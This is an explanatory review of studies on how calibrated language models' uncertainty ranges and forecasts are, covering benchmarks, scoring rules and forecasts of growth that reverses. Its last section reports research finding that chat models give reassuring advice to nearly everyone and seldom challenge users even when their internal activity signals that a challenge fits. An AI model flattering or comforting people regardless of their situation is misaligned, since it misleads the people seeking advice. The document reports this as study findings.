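Qin and Andriushchenko generated the questions in QuantSightBench from news articles, looking for quantities that would become known between September 2025 and January 2026. One question was about the silver market's supply deficit in 2025, which was 117.6 million ounces. About a quarter of the questions concern business, finance and technology, and the rest cover subjects from politics to sport.

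The models gave 90% ranges in three settings. In the first, they saw only the question. In the second, they also saw some background information, and in the third, they could also search about 320,000 news articles. The table gives coverage in the third setting for eight of the 11 models.

| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
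| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

On 1,000 independent questions, a perfectly calibrated model would rarely fall outside 88% to 92%, so chance is unlikely to explain these shortfalls. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did better than their predecessors.

Search helped open-weight models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 most. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had slightly lower coverage with search than with background information alone.

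Some of the questions were not really forecasts. Two of the paper's three example questions are about the yearly climate finance that developed countries agreed to provide by 2035 ($300 billion) and the death toll of the Air India crash in Ahmedabad (260). Governments had agreed on the first figure in November 2024, and officials had established the second by the summer of 2025. If many questions are like these, coverage on real forecasts is probably lower than in the table.

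### Why very wide ranges don't win

To penalize width, researchers usually use the interval score, also called the Winkler score:

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the true value to the range).

Here l and u are the ends of the range, and α is the allowed probability that the true value falls outside it. The distance is zero if the range contains the true value. Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the range misses adds as much to the score as 20 units of width.

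The table scores three 90% ranges for the café from the earlier example, in thousands of dollars.

| Result | Probability | −15 to 35 | −60 to 90 | −500 to 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 60 | 10% | 50 + 20 × 45 = 950 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Loss of 10 | 40% | 50 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Gain of 30 | 40% | 50 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Gain of 90 | 10% | 50 + 20 × 55 = 1,150 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Average | | 250 | 150 | 1,000 |

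The narrow range scores best for four cafés in five, but its rare misses are penalized so heavily that its average score is worse than that of the range from −60 to 90. The widest range never misses but has the worst average. No range has an average below 150, so a forecaster who knows the café's odds does best by reporting them honestly.

The quantities in QuantSightBench have very different sizes, so Qin and Andriushchenko applied the score to logarithms, which makes errors count by their ratio to the true value. A range of 100 to 200 scores 0.69 if it contains the true value. If the true value is 400, the score is 14.6. (Logarithms need positive numbers, so this version could not score a café that might lose money.)

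Claude Opus 4.6 had a better average score than GPT-5.4, 7.00 against 7.32, despite its lower coverage. GPT-5.1 also beat GPT-5.4 on this measure.

### Wider on harder questions, but not wide enough

All 11 models tended to give wider ranges, relative to the true value, when the middle of the range was further from it. But they didn't widen them enough to keep coverage at 90% on harder questions. Coverage fell from about 86% on questions where a model needed one search step to 65% where it took five. Qin and Andriushchenko think the extra steps are a sign of harder questions, not a cause of worse ranges.

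Coverage also fell as quantities grew. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000. For several models, the share above 100,000 was less than half. Some of this decline may come from grouping questions by their answers. Quantities that turned out unexpectedly large end up in the higher groups, so even a calibrated forecaster would miss more often there.

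More reasoning usually raised coverage. With background information but no search, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65.4% at low reasoning effort to 72.6% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained two to three percentage points. GPT-5.1's coverage was highest at medium effort, at 78.4%, and fell to 76.0% at high effort.

The three models tested at several confidence levels gave wider ranges when asked for 95% instead of 80%, but their coverage fell further short of the higher target. When the prompt did not specify a level, coverage dropped from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

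People asking for advice rarely specify a confidence level. GPT-5.1's forecast of Montreal's population in 2027 included an unrequested "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million, without a probability. A range that contains the true value two times in three is not an error if nobody asked for 90%, but a reader could easily assume it covers nearly every possible outcome.

### Asking for more certainty

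Small, older models hardly responded to the requested confidence level. In FermiEval, Epstein and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model on 500 estimation questions from Science Olympiad contests, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The models gave their ranges in powers of ten, and coverage stayed roughly constant as the requested level rose from 90% to 99.8%.

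For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers also built ranges from token probabilities. They asked the model for a single power of ten, read the probabilities of its most likely answers, and collected answers from most to least likely until their combined probability reached the target.

| Requested level | Coverage of stated ranges | Coverage of ranges from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
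| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

GPT-4o-mini therefore assigned substantial probability to answers outside the ranges it stated. This suggests that at least some of the narrowing happens when the model turns its estimates into a range. However, format was not the only difference, because the model could reason briefly before stating a range, whereas the token probabilities came from an immediate answer.

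The ranges from token probabilities had greater coverage than the stated ranges but a worse interval score at the 90% level, 33.3 against 27.9. Their interval scores were better at the two higher levels.

Token probabilities are not always the better guide, as GPT-4o's extreme ones for the 70/30 target showed.

### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation, which they call the perception tunnel, for the constant coverage. They suppose that a model has inferred a full distribution for the answer but in each reply uses only one continuous slice of it, as if that slice were the whole distribution. The slice contains a share β of the total probability, and its position varies at random between replies.

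Suppose a model's full distribution for a café's daily customers is uniform from 0 to 100, and β is 0.6. The correct 90% range is 5 to 95. In one reply the model might use only the slice from 20 to 80 and state a 90% range of 23 to 77, which contains 54% of the full distribution.

If the full distribution is calibrated, coverage equals β times the requested level, so it cannot exceed β. With β at 0.65, requests for 90%, 95% and 99% ranges would give coverage of 59%, 62% and 64%, which is roughly what GPT-4o-mini's stated ranges achieved.

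Other explanations also predict coverage that levels off. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* and *The samplr package* describe a psychological model in which people base their ranges on a small sample of possible values. Suppose someone thinks of n values and reports the smallest and largest. A new value is equally likely to fall in any of n + 1 positions relative to those values, and two of those positions are outside the range, so the range contains the new value with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). With five values this is 67%, whether the person was asked for a 90% or a 99% range.

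The researchers could separate these explanations by asking the same question many times, then taking the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that, under the tunnel hypothesis, this recovers the correct 90% range. In the customer example, the lower ends vary evenly between 3 and 43, so their 5th percentile is 5. The upper ends vary evenly between 57 and 97, so their 95th percentile is 95.

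If the model were reporting the extremes of five values instead, the combined range would contain about 98% of the distribution. If it repeated one narrow range, combining the replies would change nothing. The last result is quite possible, because post-trained models often repeat themselves. Epstein and colleagues did not run this test, and they left a related method out of their experiments because repeated sampling was too expensive.

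### Ages at death

A second test is to have models judge a range whose width someone else chose. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* reports that people judge such ranges well but make their own far too narrow.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a person's sex and current age. They asked each model for a guess of the person's age at death and the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The correct probability came from US life tables.

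This is closer to the café example than a Fermi question is, because ages at death vary by chance and their actual spread is known. On the hardest questions, which allowed an error of only one year, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average when the true figure was 9.6%. On easier questions, the probabilities they stated tended to be too low. Their confidence changed too little with the width of the range, so they made the spread look too small on the hardest questions and too large on the easier ones.

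The average calibration error was 0.150 for the six chat models and 0.037 for the five reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3's confidence averaged 80% and barely changed with question difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error of 0.025.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model but had different post-training. The error was 0.124 for V3 and 0.031 for R1, the reasoning model. A model whose post-training includes reinforcement learning can therefore still estimate spread well, at least for a distribution as well documented as human lifespan.

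Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when it had to write out a distribution itself. In an experiment in *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026), it was given eight similar examples and produced nine percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. It set the upper percentiles too low, which made its distributions too narrow. In a cost forecast, that error would understate the highest costs.

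### What a model's estimate is worth in data

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested language models' estimates of population statistics. The researchers created 178 targets from data on salaries, company finance and health, such as the average weight of US adults who have both diabetes and a particular level of mercury in their blood. They chose most of the conditions that define each group at random so that the answers were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

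Each model chose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and set its parameters. A normal distribution with a mean of 80 kilograms and a standard deviation of 2, for example, implies a 95% range of about 76 to 84 kilograms.

To judge accuracy, the researchers compared the models' estimates with estimates from a few randomly chosen records. They concluded that the models' estimates were about as accurate as estimates based on five records, though that number varied by subject. The table shows how often o4-mini's estimate was closer to the truth than the estimate from the records.

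| Subject | Against 5 records | Against 10 | Against 20 | Against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 37% | 22% | 13% | 9% |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| Health | 74% | 60% | 47% | 38% |

By this measure, o4-mini's knowledge of health was equivalent to 10 to 20 records, and its knowledge of salaries to fewer than five. On company finance, estimates from 30 records were no harder for the model to beat than estimates from five, perhaps because a few huge deals can distort even the larger sample. Estimates that combined the model's belief with the records were usually more accurate than estimates from the records alone.

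The models were overconfident about company finance and health but underconfident about salaries. If a normal distribution is calibrated, 95% of true values fall within two standard deviations of the mean. For the best models, just over 80% of health values fell within that distance, while reaching 80% for company finance took three standard deviations. All the models also tended to overestimate, so some of their distributions were centered too high as well as too narrow. Asking for percentiles instead of parameters made little difference.

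In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from newer models on similar data. They put 400 questions about salaries, health and personality traits to 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

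The wording of the prompts may explain part of the difference. Renda and colleagues told the models to express their own uncertainty about the true average. The example prompt from Hobor and colleagues asks for a "95% confidence interval", which in survey reports normally describes sampling error. For a share of 20% among 500 people, sampling error is about 3.5 percentage points either way. A model that reported sampling error would give a narrow range even if it was quite unsure of the share.

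Inaccurate estimates also contributed. On the health survey questions that asked for a percentage, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%.

Unlike in QuantSightBench, more reasoning did not reliably help. It made the ranges wider but did not significantly raise coverage. One possible reason is that QuantSightBench gave models background information to reason about, while the models here could draw only on their training.

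Both studies mostly concern averages and proportions, which are much less uncertain than individual results. If 100 independent cafés had the odds in the earlier example, their average result would have a standard deviation of about $4,000, compared with $38,000 for a single café. An adviser could give an accurate range for the average and still mislead an owner who took it as a range for their own business.

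### Comparisons with people and base models

People are also bad at stating ranges for uncertain quantities. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, participants' first 90% ranges contained the true value only 30% to 34% of the time, depending on the experimental condition.

Studies request ranges at different confidence levels, so their coverage figures are hard to compare directly. A rough alternative is to calculate how much wider the ranges would have to be to reach the requested level, assuming they are centred correctly and the errors follow a bell curve. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90% ranges contained the true value 79.1% of the time. A 90% range extends 1.64 standard deviations either side of the centre and a 79.1% range extends 1.26, so the model's ranges would have to be 1.3 times as wide.

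| Ranges | Requested level | Coverage | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, news questions | 90% | 79.1% | 1.3 times |
| DeepSeek v3.2, news questions | 90% | 61.5% | 1.9 times |
| Small models, Fermi questions | 99% | 65% | 2.8 times |
| Best result on population statistics | 95% | 44% | 3.4 times |
| People, estimation questions | 90% | 30–34% | about 4 times |

The calculation treats every miss as a sign that the range was too narrow, so it overstates how narrow the ranges were when some were simply in the wrong place. The people also answered different questions from the models, so the table does not show that models are better calibrated than people. *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) describes a study that will compare the two directly, checking whether the distributions they report are narrower than the true ones.

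None of these studies compares one model's stated ranges before and after preference tuning, so they don't show which part of training makes the ranges too narrow. Epstein et al. and Hobor et al. brought coverage close to the target with conformal prediction, which adjusts the ranges based on past errors, but this doesn't show what caused the errors.

Base models do not reliably follow a request for a range, so Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, had base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 continue series of numbers and scored the distribution of the continuations. Gruver and colleagues had used the same approach and found GPT-4 less well calibrated than GPT-3. They suspected that reinforcement learning from human feedback was the cause, but GPT-4 also splits numbers into tokens differently.

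These methods measure the spread of a model's sampled answers, not the ranges it states. A copy saved after supervised fine-tuning can follow a request for a range, but Meta has not released one for Llama 3.1. In the Llama 3.1 experiment, post-training as a whole made forecasts much worse when rapid growth reversed but hardly affected them when growth was linear.

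## Forecasts of growth that may reverse

The Llama 3.1 comparison is one part of a larger study by Merrill and colleagues, who tested about 30 models on quantities that grow quickly and may then collapse, such as epidemics and house prices. More capable models often made worse long-range forecasts. Their ranges were wider than those of weaker models, and the top of the range was sometimes far too high.

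### Forecasting a strategy game

The main test used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. The computer played every side. Merrill and colleagues stopped each game at turn 60 and gave language models a report on the civilizations and their history. The models then forecast a civilization's treasury, territory, population, number of cities, number of technologies and overall score. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes seven forecast horizons, one every 30 turns from turn 90 to turn 270. The games were new, so no model could have seen the results in training.

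For each quantity, a model gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. The 10th and 90th mark the ends of an 80% range.

Merrill and colleagues then compared two rankings of the models, one by forecasting score and one by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, so more capable models tended to forecast better, but it was −0.42 at 210 turns. The correlation was +0.45 on yes-or-no questions about the same games, such as whether a treasury would be larger than at turn 60.

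The correlation of −0.42 is quite uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.72 to −0.02, and much of the effect comes from treasuries, which fell by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of games. The correlation was −0.46 for treasury and −0.36 for territory, but only about −0.1 for population and number of cities. It was positive for overall score and for technologies, which a civilization cannot lose in these games. But the correlation stayed negative when the researchers left out any one company's models.

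### Scoring five percentiles

Suppose a café has 100 delivery orders a week and the number has been rising fast. Two advisers forecast weekly orders a year from now. One expects little further growth, and the other extends the trend. Growth then stalls, and the café ends up with 150 orders a week.

The quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, scores each percentile separately. If q is the forecast for the percentile at level τ (0.9 for the 90th) and y is the outcome, the loss is

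τ × (y − q) if y is at least q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q.

For the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 for each order by which the forecast is too low and 0.1 for each order by which it is too high. A forecaster therefore minimizes the average penalty by choosing a value that the outcome exceeds one time in ten.

| Percentile | Cautious forecast | Loss | Growth forecast | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
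| 10th | 60 | 9.0 | 60 | 9.0 |
| 25th | 80 | 17.5 | 100 | 12.5 |
| 50th | 100 | 25.0 | 500 | 175.0 |
| 75th | 120 | 22.5 | 1,000 | 212.5 |
| 90th | 200 | 5.0 | 3,000 | 285.0 |
| Average | | 15.8 | | 138.8 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is twice the quantile loss averaged over all percentiles, not just five. Lower scores are better. Merrill and colleagues filled the gaps between the five percentiles with straight lines. Doubling the averages in the table gives a rough CRPS of 32 for the cautious forecast and 278 for the growth forecast.

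### Better odds, worse amounts

The CRPS can also be written as

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1(y ≤ z))² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and the last term is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. The squared difference is the Brier score for the question "Will there be at most z orders?", so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold.

This is how a model can do better on yes-or-no questions and worse on whole distributions. The cautious forecast gives a 50% chance of more than 100 orders, and the growth forecast gives 75%. There were 150 orders, so their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.0625, and the growth forecast does better. But it also gives a 10% to 25% chance of exceeding each threshold between 1,000 and 3,000 orders, and none of them was reached. Each of those 2,000 thresholds adds at most 0.0625 to its score. Together they add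 65, about twice the cautious forecast's total score across all thresholds. The growth forecast would be more useful to an owner deciding whether to keep a driver for 100 orders, and much less useful to one deciding how big a kitchen to lease.

Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal within a single set of forecasts. For the four quantities that often fall, they used the five percentiles to calculate the probability each model gave to an above-median outcome. More capable models had better Brier scores for those probabilities (+0.50) but worse CRPS for the same forecasts (−0.51).

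On historical measles data, the researchers repeated the comparison at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of outcomes. More capable models had better Brier scores at all nine but a worse CRPS. Their worse CRPS must therefore come mostly from thresholds above nearly all the actual outcomes, where they gave some probability to enormous outbreaks.

### Wider ranges in the wrong place

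The separate quantile losses show that the error arises mainly at the 90th percentile. For the four game quantities that often fall, the correlation between capability and accuracy at that percentile dropped from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while the correlation at the 10th percentile changed little. More capable models raised the top of the range to follow the growth and left the bottom roughly where it was. The distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles, relative to the size of the quantity, rose with capability (correlation +0.73).

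This counts against the claim that models always understate variance. In the café example, the cautious 80% range runs from 60 to 200 orders and the growth range from 60 to 3,000. Both contain the outcome, but the growth range, which implies far more variance, scores worse.

The wider ranges still didn't extend high enough in most cases. At the longest game horizon, 39% of outcomes were above the models' 90th percentiles, when only 10% should have been. For measles forecasts 16 weeks ahead, the share was 79%. More capable models came closer to 10%, although their scores were worse.

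Even when most of a forecaster's predictions are too low, a few that are too high can account for most of its total penalty. Suppose the 90th percentile is 100 cases too low in eight outbreaks, exactly right in a ninth, and a million cases too high in a tenth. The penalty is 90 for each of the eight low forecasts, 720 in total, and 100,000 for the high one. An overestimate of a case count can be off by any amount, while an underestimate can't be off by more than the true count. The measles scores fit this pattern. At 16 weeks, three Mistral models had an average CRPS of about 390 to 420 cases, among the best, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a Grok model each averaged more than 100,000.

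A small number of extreme overestimates explains the losses better than the account Merrill and colleagues give. They describe outcomes in the upper tail as rare and say that raised 90th percentiles cause the losses in the more common, ordinary cases. That is hard to reconcile with the measles outcomes, which were above the 90th percentile 79% of the time.

Treasury forecasts show the opposite error. Lee and colleagues report that about half of treasury outcomes at the last two horizons fell below the stated 10th percentile. That percentile was much too high because it did not drop when treasuries collapsed.

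### Epidemics and straight lines

Many features of a strategy game could cause forecasting errors, so Merrill and colleagues also simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Infections grew roughly exponentially until a public health measure reduced transmission. The language models saw the first 60 days as unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The measure always began at least ten days after day 60.

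More capable models did worse on these series, with a correlation of −0.62. They did better on comparison series that grew in a straight line, dropped suddenly and then resumed the same trend (+0.61), and also when the drop was permanent (+0.70). The crash therefore has to follow accelerating growth for more capable models to do worse, because extending an exponential curve for 210 days multiplies a small error many times over.

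### Base and tuned Llama models

The comparison most relevant to post-training used the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each of the four models produced ten continuations of each series, for 100 new epidemic series and 100 straight-line series, and Merrill and colleagues calculated the CRPS from the ten continuations. The table shows the results for the epidemics at 210 days.

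| Size | Median CRPS, base | Median CRPS, tuned | Series where tuning raised the CRPS at least tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| 405 billion | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |

On the straight-line series, tuning never raised the score tenfold at that horizon. On the epidemic series, it never did so at 16 days, but at 90 days it did so in 27% and 51% of cases. The larger base model also did worse than the smaller one. The smaller tuned model was only slightly worse than its base version on a typical epidemic, but much worse on a large minority of epidemics.

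A loss of sampling spread cannot explain increases this large. If tuning left a model's median unchanged and only narrowed the spread of its continuations, the CRPS could rise only so far. When the outcome is a distance d from the median, a forecast with no spread has a CRPS of d. The base model's CRPS is at least d/4, because at every threshold between the median and the outcome it puts at least 50% probability on the wrong side, which adds at least 0.5² = 0.25 per unit of distance. Narrowing alone can therefore at most quadruple the score, apart from chance variation in the ten samples. In the series with tenfold increases, tuning must have moved the forecasts or widened them.

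Some of the paper's tables label the effect "RLHF", but it reflects all of Meta's post-training. The models also received bare numbers without the chat format normally used with tuned models. The straight-line series in this experiment had no crash, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the growth's shape from the effect of the reversal.

Gruver and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4 was poorly calibrated, a sign that a more capable model could be a worse forecaster. GPT-4 predicted synthetic series considerably better than GPT-3 did, but it predicted real series slightly worse.

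### Measles, house prices, inflation and COVID-19

Merrill and colleagues repeated the test on historical data. The measles series covered US states from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine, and they showed the models the first 12 weeks of each season's rise. The housing series ended in December 2005, shortly before the crash. The table gives the correlation between capability and CRPS at long horizons when the models saw only numbers.

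| Series | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30 | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas | 30 | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 30 | −0.59 |
| Measles in 1,339 state seasons, 20 weeks ahead | 28 | −0.41 |

For measles forecasts two weeks ahead, the correlation was +0.64. As in the games, more capable models followed the trend better in the short run, when following it was correct.

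Influenza forecasts did not show the same problem, which suggests that disease data in general do not cause it. The correlation was +0.14 for 50 recent regional seasons and +0.22 for explosive epidemics between 1919 and 1951, and neither differed significantly from zero. Merrill and colleagues conclude that influenza does not grow fast enough to trigger the effect. The historical test included only seven models, so it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

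### Telling the model what the numbers are

Adding a general warning to the prompt that the current trend may or may not continue had little effect. The correlation stayed at −0.60 for COVID-19 and −0.50 for hyperinflation, though it weakened to −0.26 for housing.

Naming the data helped more, but not for every dataset. When the prompt gave the country and starting date, the COVID-19 correlation went from −0.49 to +0.39. This change may come from training data that covered the pandemic, so it isn't clear evidence of better reasoning about uncertainty. Naming the data also removed the negative correlation for housing and weakened it for measles and the simulated epidemics, but made no difference for hyperinflation.

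When Merrill and colleagues asked four models what had happened in each of the 12 hyperinflations, 46 of the 48 answers identified the crisis. Claude Opus 4.6 even mentioned the right scenario while forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s. Its reply said that a currency reform could stabilize them, but its numerical forecasts didn't reflect that possibility. They followed the trend, and the medians were about seven million times the actual outcome.

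For measles, adding a single sentence saying that the numbers described a communicable disease moved the 20-week correlation between capability and error from −0.50 to −0.08. The forecasts could still have been poorly calibrated, however. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a November paper with the same main title as the June one, examined a smaller set of measles forecasts made with and without labels. At 20 weeks, 85.5% of outcomes were above the stated 75th percentile without labels and 91.8% with them, when no more than 25% should have been. Labels may therefore have prevented some extreme overestimates while making the usual underestimates more common.

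More detailed information seems to help capable models more. Lee and colleagues also ran a disease simulator and gave the models the disease's parameters and the first 20 days of infections. More capable models forecast the next 20 to 40 days better (+0.75). Still, only 7 of the 24 models beat a forecast made with the standard epidemic equations using only the same information.

More reasoning did not remove the problem. Among the 11 models that reasoned by default during the game forecasts, the correlation at the longest horizon was −0.56, though with so few models this could be chance. Turning on extended reasoning for three leading models barely changed their measles scores at 16 and 20 weeks.

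### How often growth has to reverse

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and inflation series because the growth had reversed. They acknowledge that they therefore cannot say how often models fail this way in actual use.

In the café example, if orders had reached 2,000 a week instead of 150, the average quantile loss would have been 931 for the cautious forecast and 454 for the growth forecast. The growth forecast's loss is 123 higher than the cautious forecast's when growth stalls and 477 lower when it continues, so forecasting growth is the better policy if growth continues more than about one time in five. Data made up entirely of reversals cannot show which adviser to trust. A set of epidemics that kept growing would have helped, but the study did not include one.

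The measles data were meant to avoid this problem, since Merrill and colleagues required at least 50 cases at the peak but did not otherwise select seasons by severity. But Lee and colleagues point out that the study used each complete season to place the start of the forecast before the peak. Health officials in the middle of an outbreak don't know whether the peak is still to come.

The November paper also redesigned the game test, and more capable models did better on full distributions. The researchers replayed each of eight games 1,000 times from turn 60 so they could compare forecasts with a distribution of outcomes instead of a single one. The correlation between capability and performance was +0.59 overall and positive at every horizon up to 150 turns. A shorter maximum horizon doesn't explain the difference from the May result, which was already −0.36 at 150 turns. However, many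 of the models and questions were new, and the new questions about amounts left out treasuries, which had shown the strongest reversal in May.

The forecasts were still poor. At 150 turns, 55.8% of outcomes were above the stated 75th percentile, and the models' 90% ranges contained only 22% to 77% of outcomes. Most of the quantities grew strongly after turn 60, and the models underestimated this growth. The best model's normalized error was 0.402, compared with 0.070 for a simple forecast that added the changes seen in other games to the current value.

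## The advice, options and scenarios that models offer

Few people ask a chatbot for percentiles when they want advice. They describe a problem, and the reply may comfort them, recommend an option or describe how things could turn out. Different people often get very similar replies. But most studies of this similarity measure tone or the option recommended, which doesn't show whether models understate the spread of outcomes, because a model could give everyone the same encouragement or recommendation along with accurate odds.

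### Reassurance for nearly everyone

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) took 1,280 Reddit posts from forums on subjects such as personal finance, marriage, depression and legal problems. They compared each post's top-rated comment, used as the human reply, with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, scored every reply on two scales. One runs from challenging to soothing. The other measures whether a reply helps the person see the situation realistically and make their own decision. The paper uses both scores to sort replies into five types, which it calls personas.

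| Type | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| Healer | Supports the person and helps them decide |
| Stoic | Challenges the person and helps them decide |
| Technician | Gives neutral, practical instructions |
| Enabler | Comforts the person without helping them decide |
| Doomer | Criticizes the person without offering a way forward |

GPT-5.4-nano classified 91.3% to 99.8% of the three models' replies as Healer, compared with 46.2% of the human replies. The effective number of types, which would be 5 if all the types were equally common, was 3.87 for people and 1.01 to 1.45 for the models. Kumar and colleagues call this narrowing "persona collapse".

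The size of the gap depends on the judge. Two other models classified the same replies, with these Healer shares:

| Judge | People | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 46.2% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 91.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.8% | 78.8% | 63.4% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 14.5% | 92.0% | 75.3% | 65.4% |

In all three judges' ratings, the models used the Healer type far more often than people did and had less variety overall. Only in GPT-5.4-nano's ratings was the type used almost every time. One of the researchers labelled 427 replies by hand, and GPT-5.4-nano's scores matched those labels 73% of the time on the first scale but only 47% on the second. The Healer type also covers more than reassurance, since it includes replies with a neutral tone that help the person decide.

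The human replies changed much more with the situation. GPT-5.4-nano classified 74% of them as Healer on a forum about domestic violence, but only 7% of those written to people who were judged to have behaved badly on a forum where people ask for that verdict. Gemini 3 Pro varied its replies the most of the three models, but 74% of its replies to people judged to have behaved badly were still Healer.

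These results are about tone, which doesn't determine the odds in a reply. A supportive reply could praise a café owner's preparation and still accurately describe the worst result, that one café in ten like this loses $60,000. A blunt prediction that the café will fail is challenging but leaves out every good result. The second scale comes closer to measuring outcome spread because its lowest score covers unsupported certainty about people or events. But that score also covers replies that take the decision away from the person, so it doesn't isolate unsupported certainty.

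### Reassurance at each stage of Olmo 3's training

Kumar and colleagues also tested Olmo 3's base model and the three stages of its Instruct line on 1,652 requests for advice. The table shows the share of Healer replies.

| Judge | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 26.9% | 70.2% | 78.2% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.4% | 27.0% | 43.0% | 37.2% |
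| Qwen3.5 27B | 5.5% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 40.3% |

According to two judges, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced the largest increase, but according to Qwen, the increase from direct preference optimization (DPO) was slightly larger. The base model was prompted in a different format, which may account for part of the SFT increase. The SFT and DPO versions both used the chat format with the same instruction, so the increase of 8 to 22 percentage points between them is better evidence for an effect of preference tuning. However, it comes from a single training run, and different preference pairs might have had a different effect.

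Variety didn't always fall as Healer replies became more common. The effective number of types fell from 3.73 to 2.33 with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, but rose from 2.48 to 3.01 with Gemma and from 2.72 to 3.05 with Qwen. Gemma and Qwen classed most of the base model's replies as Enabler, so a shift towards Healer made the mix more even. Post-training therefore didn't clearly reduce the variety in Olmo's approach to advice, although it greatly reduced the variety of meaning in its answers on other tasks.

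### When people prefer the less varied adviser

Further training can restore the variety. When Kumar and colleagues trained three versions of the final Instruct model to imitate the human replies, the effective number of types rose from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, about the human level. But the imitations often copied the tone of the human advice without its substance. In the 199 cases where the human reply was Stoic, 57% to 68% of the imitations were Doomer.

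The researchers then asked 178 people with experience of giving advice to rank replies without knowing their source. The raters placed each imitation model above the original in 23% to 25% of rankings by what the person would want immediately, and in 25% to 26% of rankings by what would help in the longer term. They also rated the imitations as less truthful and more harmful.

Raters may therefore favour a less varied model because its replies are better, not only because they like familiar or comforting text. But they were judging advice about other people's problems, and nobody followed up to see what happened, so their rankings can't show which model described the possible outcomes more accurately.

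A different kind of training worked better. It first used model-written replies chosen to match the approach of the human ones, then reinforcement learning on quality ratings. In a second study, 159 raters placed the new model above the original 49.5% of the time on immediate preference and 56.3% on longer-term help, but they thought the new model slightly more likely to do harm.

The original model also seems to have information that its replies don't use. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity before it replied identified 75% of the situations in which the human adviser had challenged the person. The model constructively challenged the person in only 5% of those situations. This resembles the gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it. However, simple features of the post's wording were also enough to identify many of these situations.

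### The same strategy for every company

Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina found a similar uniformity in business advice and named it "trendslop". In work published in the *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026, they tested seven leading models on seven strategic choices. The choices, listed in the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, included whether to stand out from competitors or compete on price, whether to favor the long term or the short term, and whether to use technology to assist workers or replace them.

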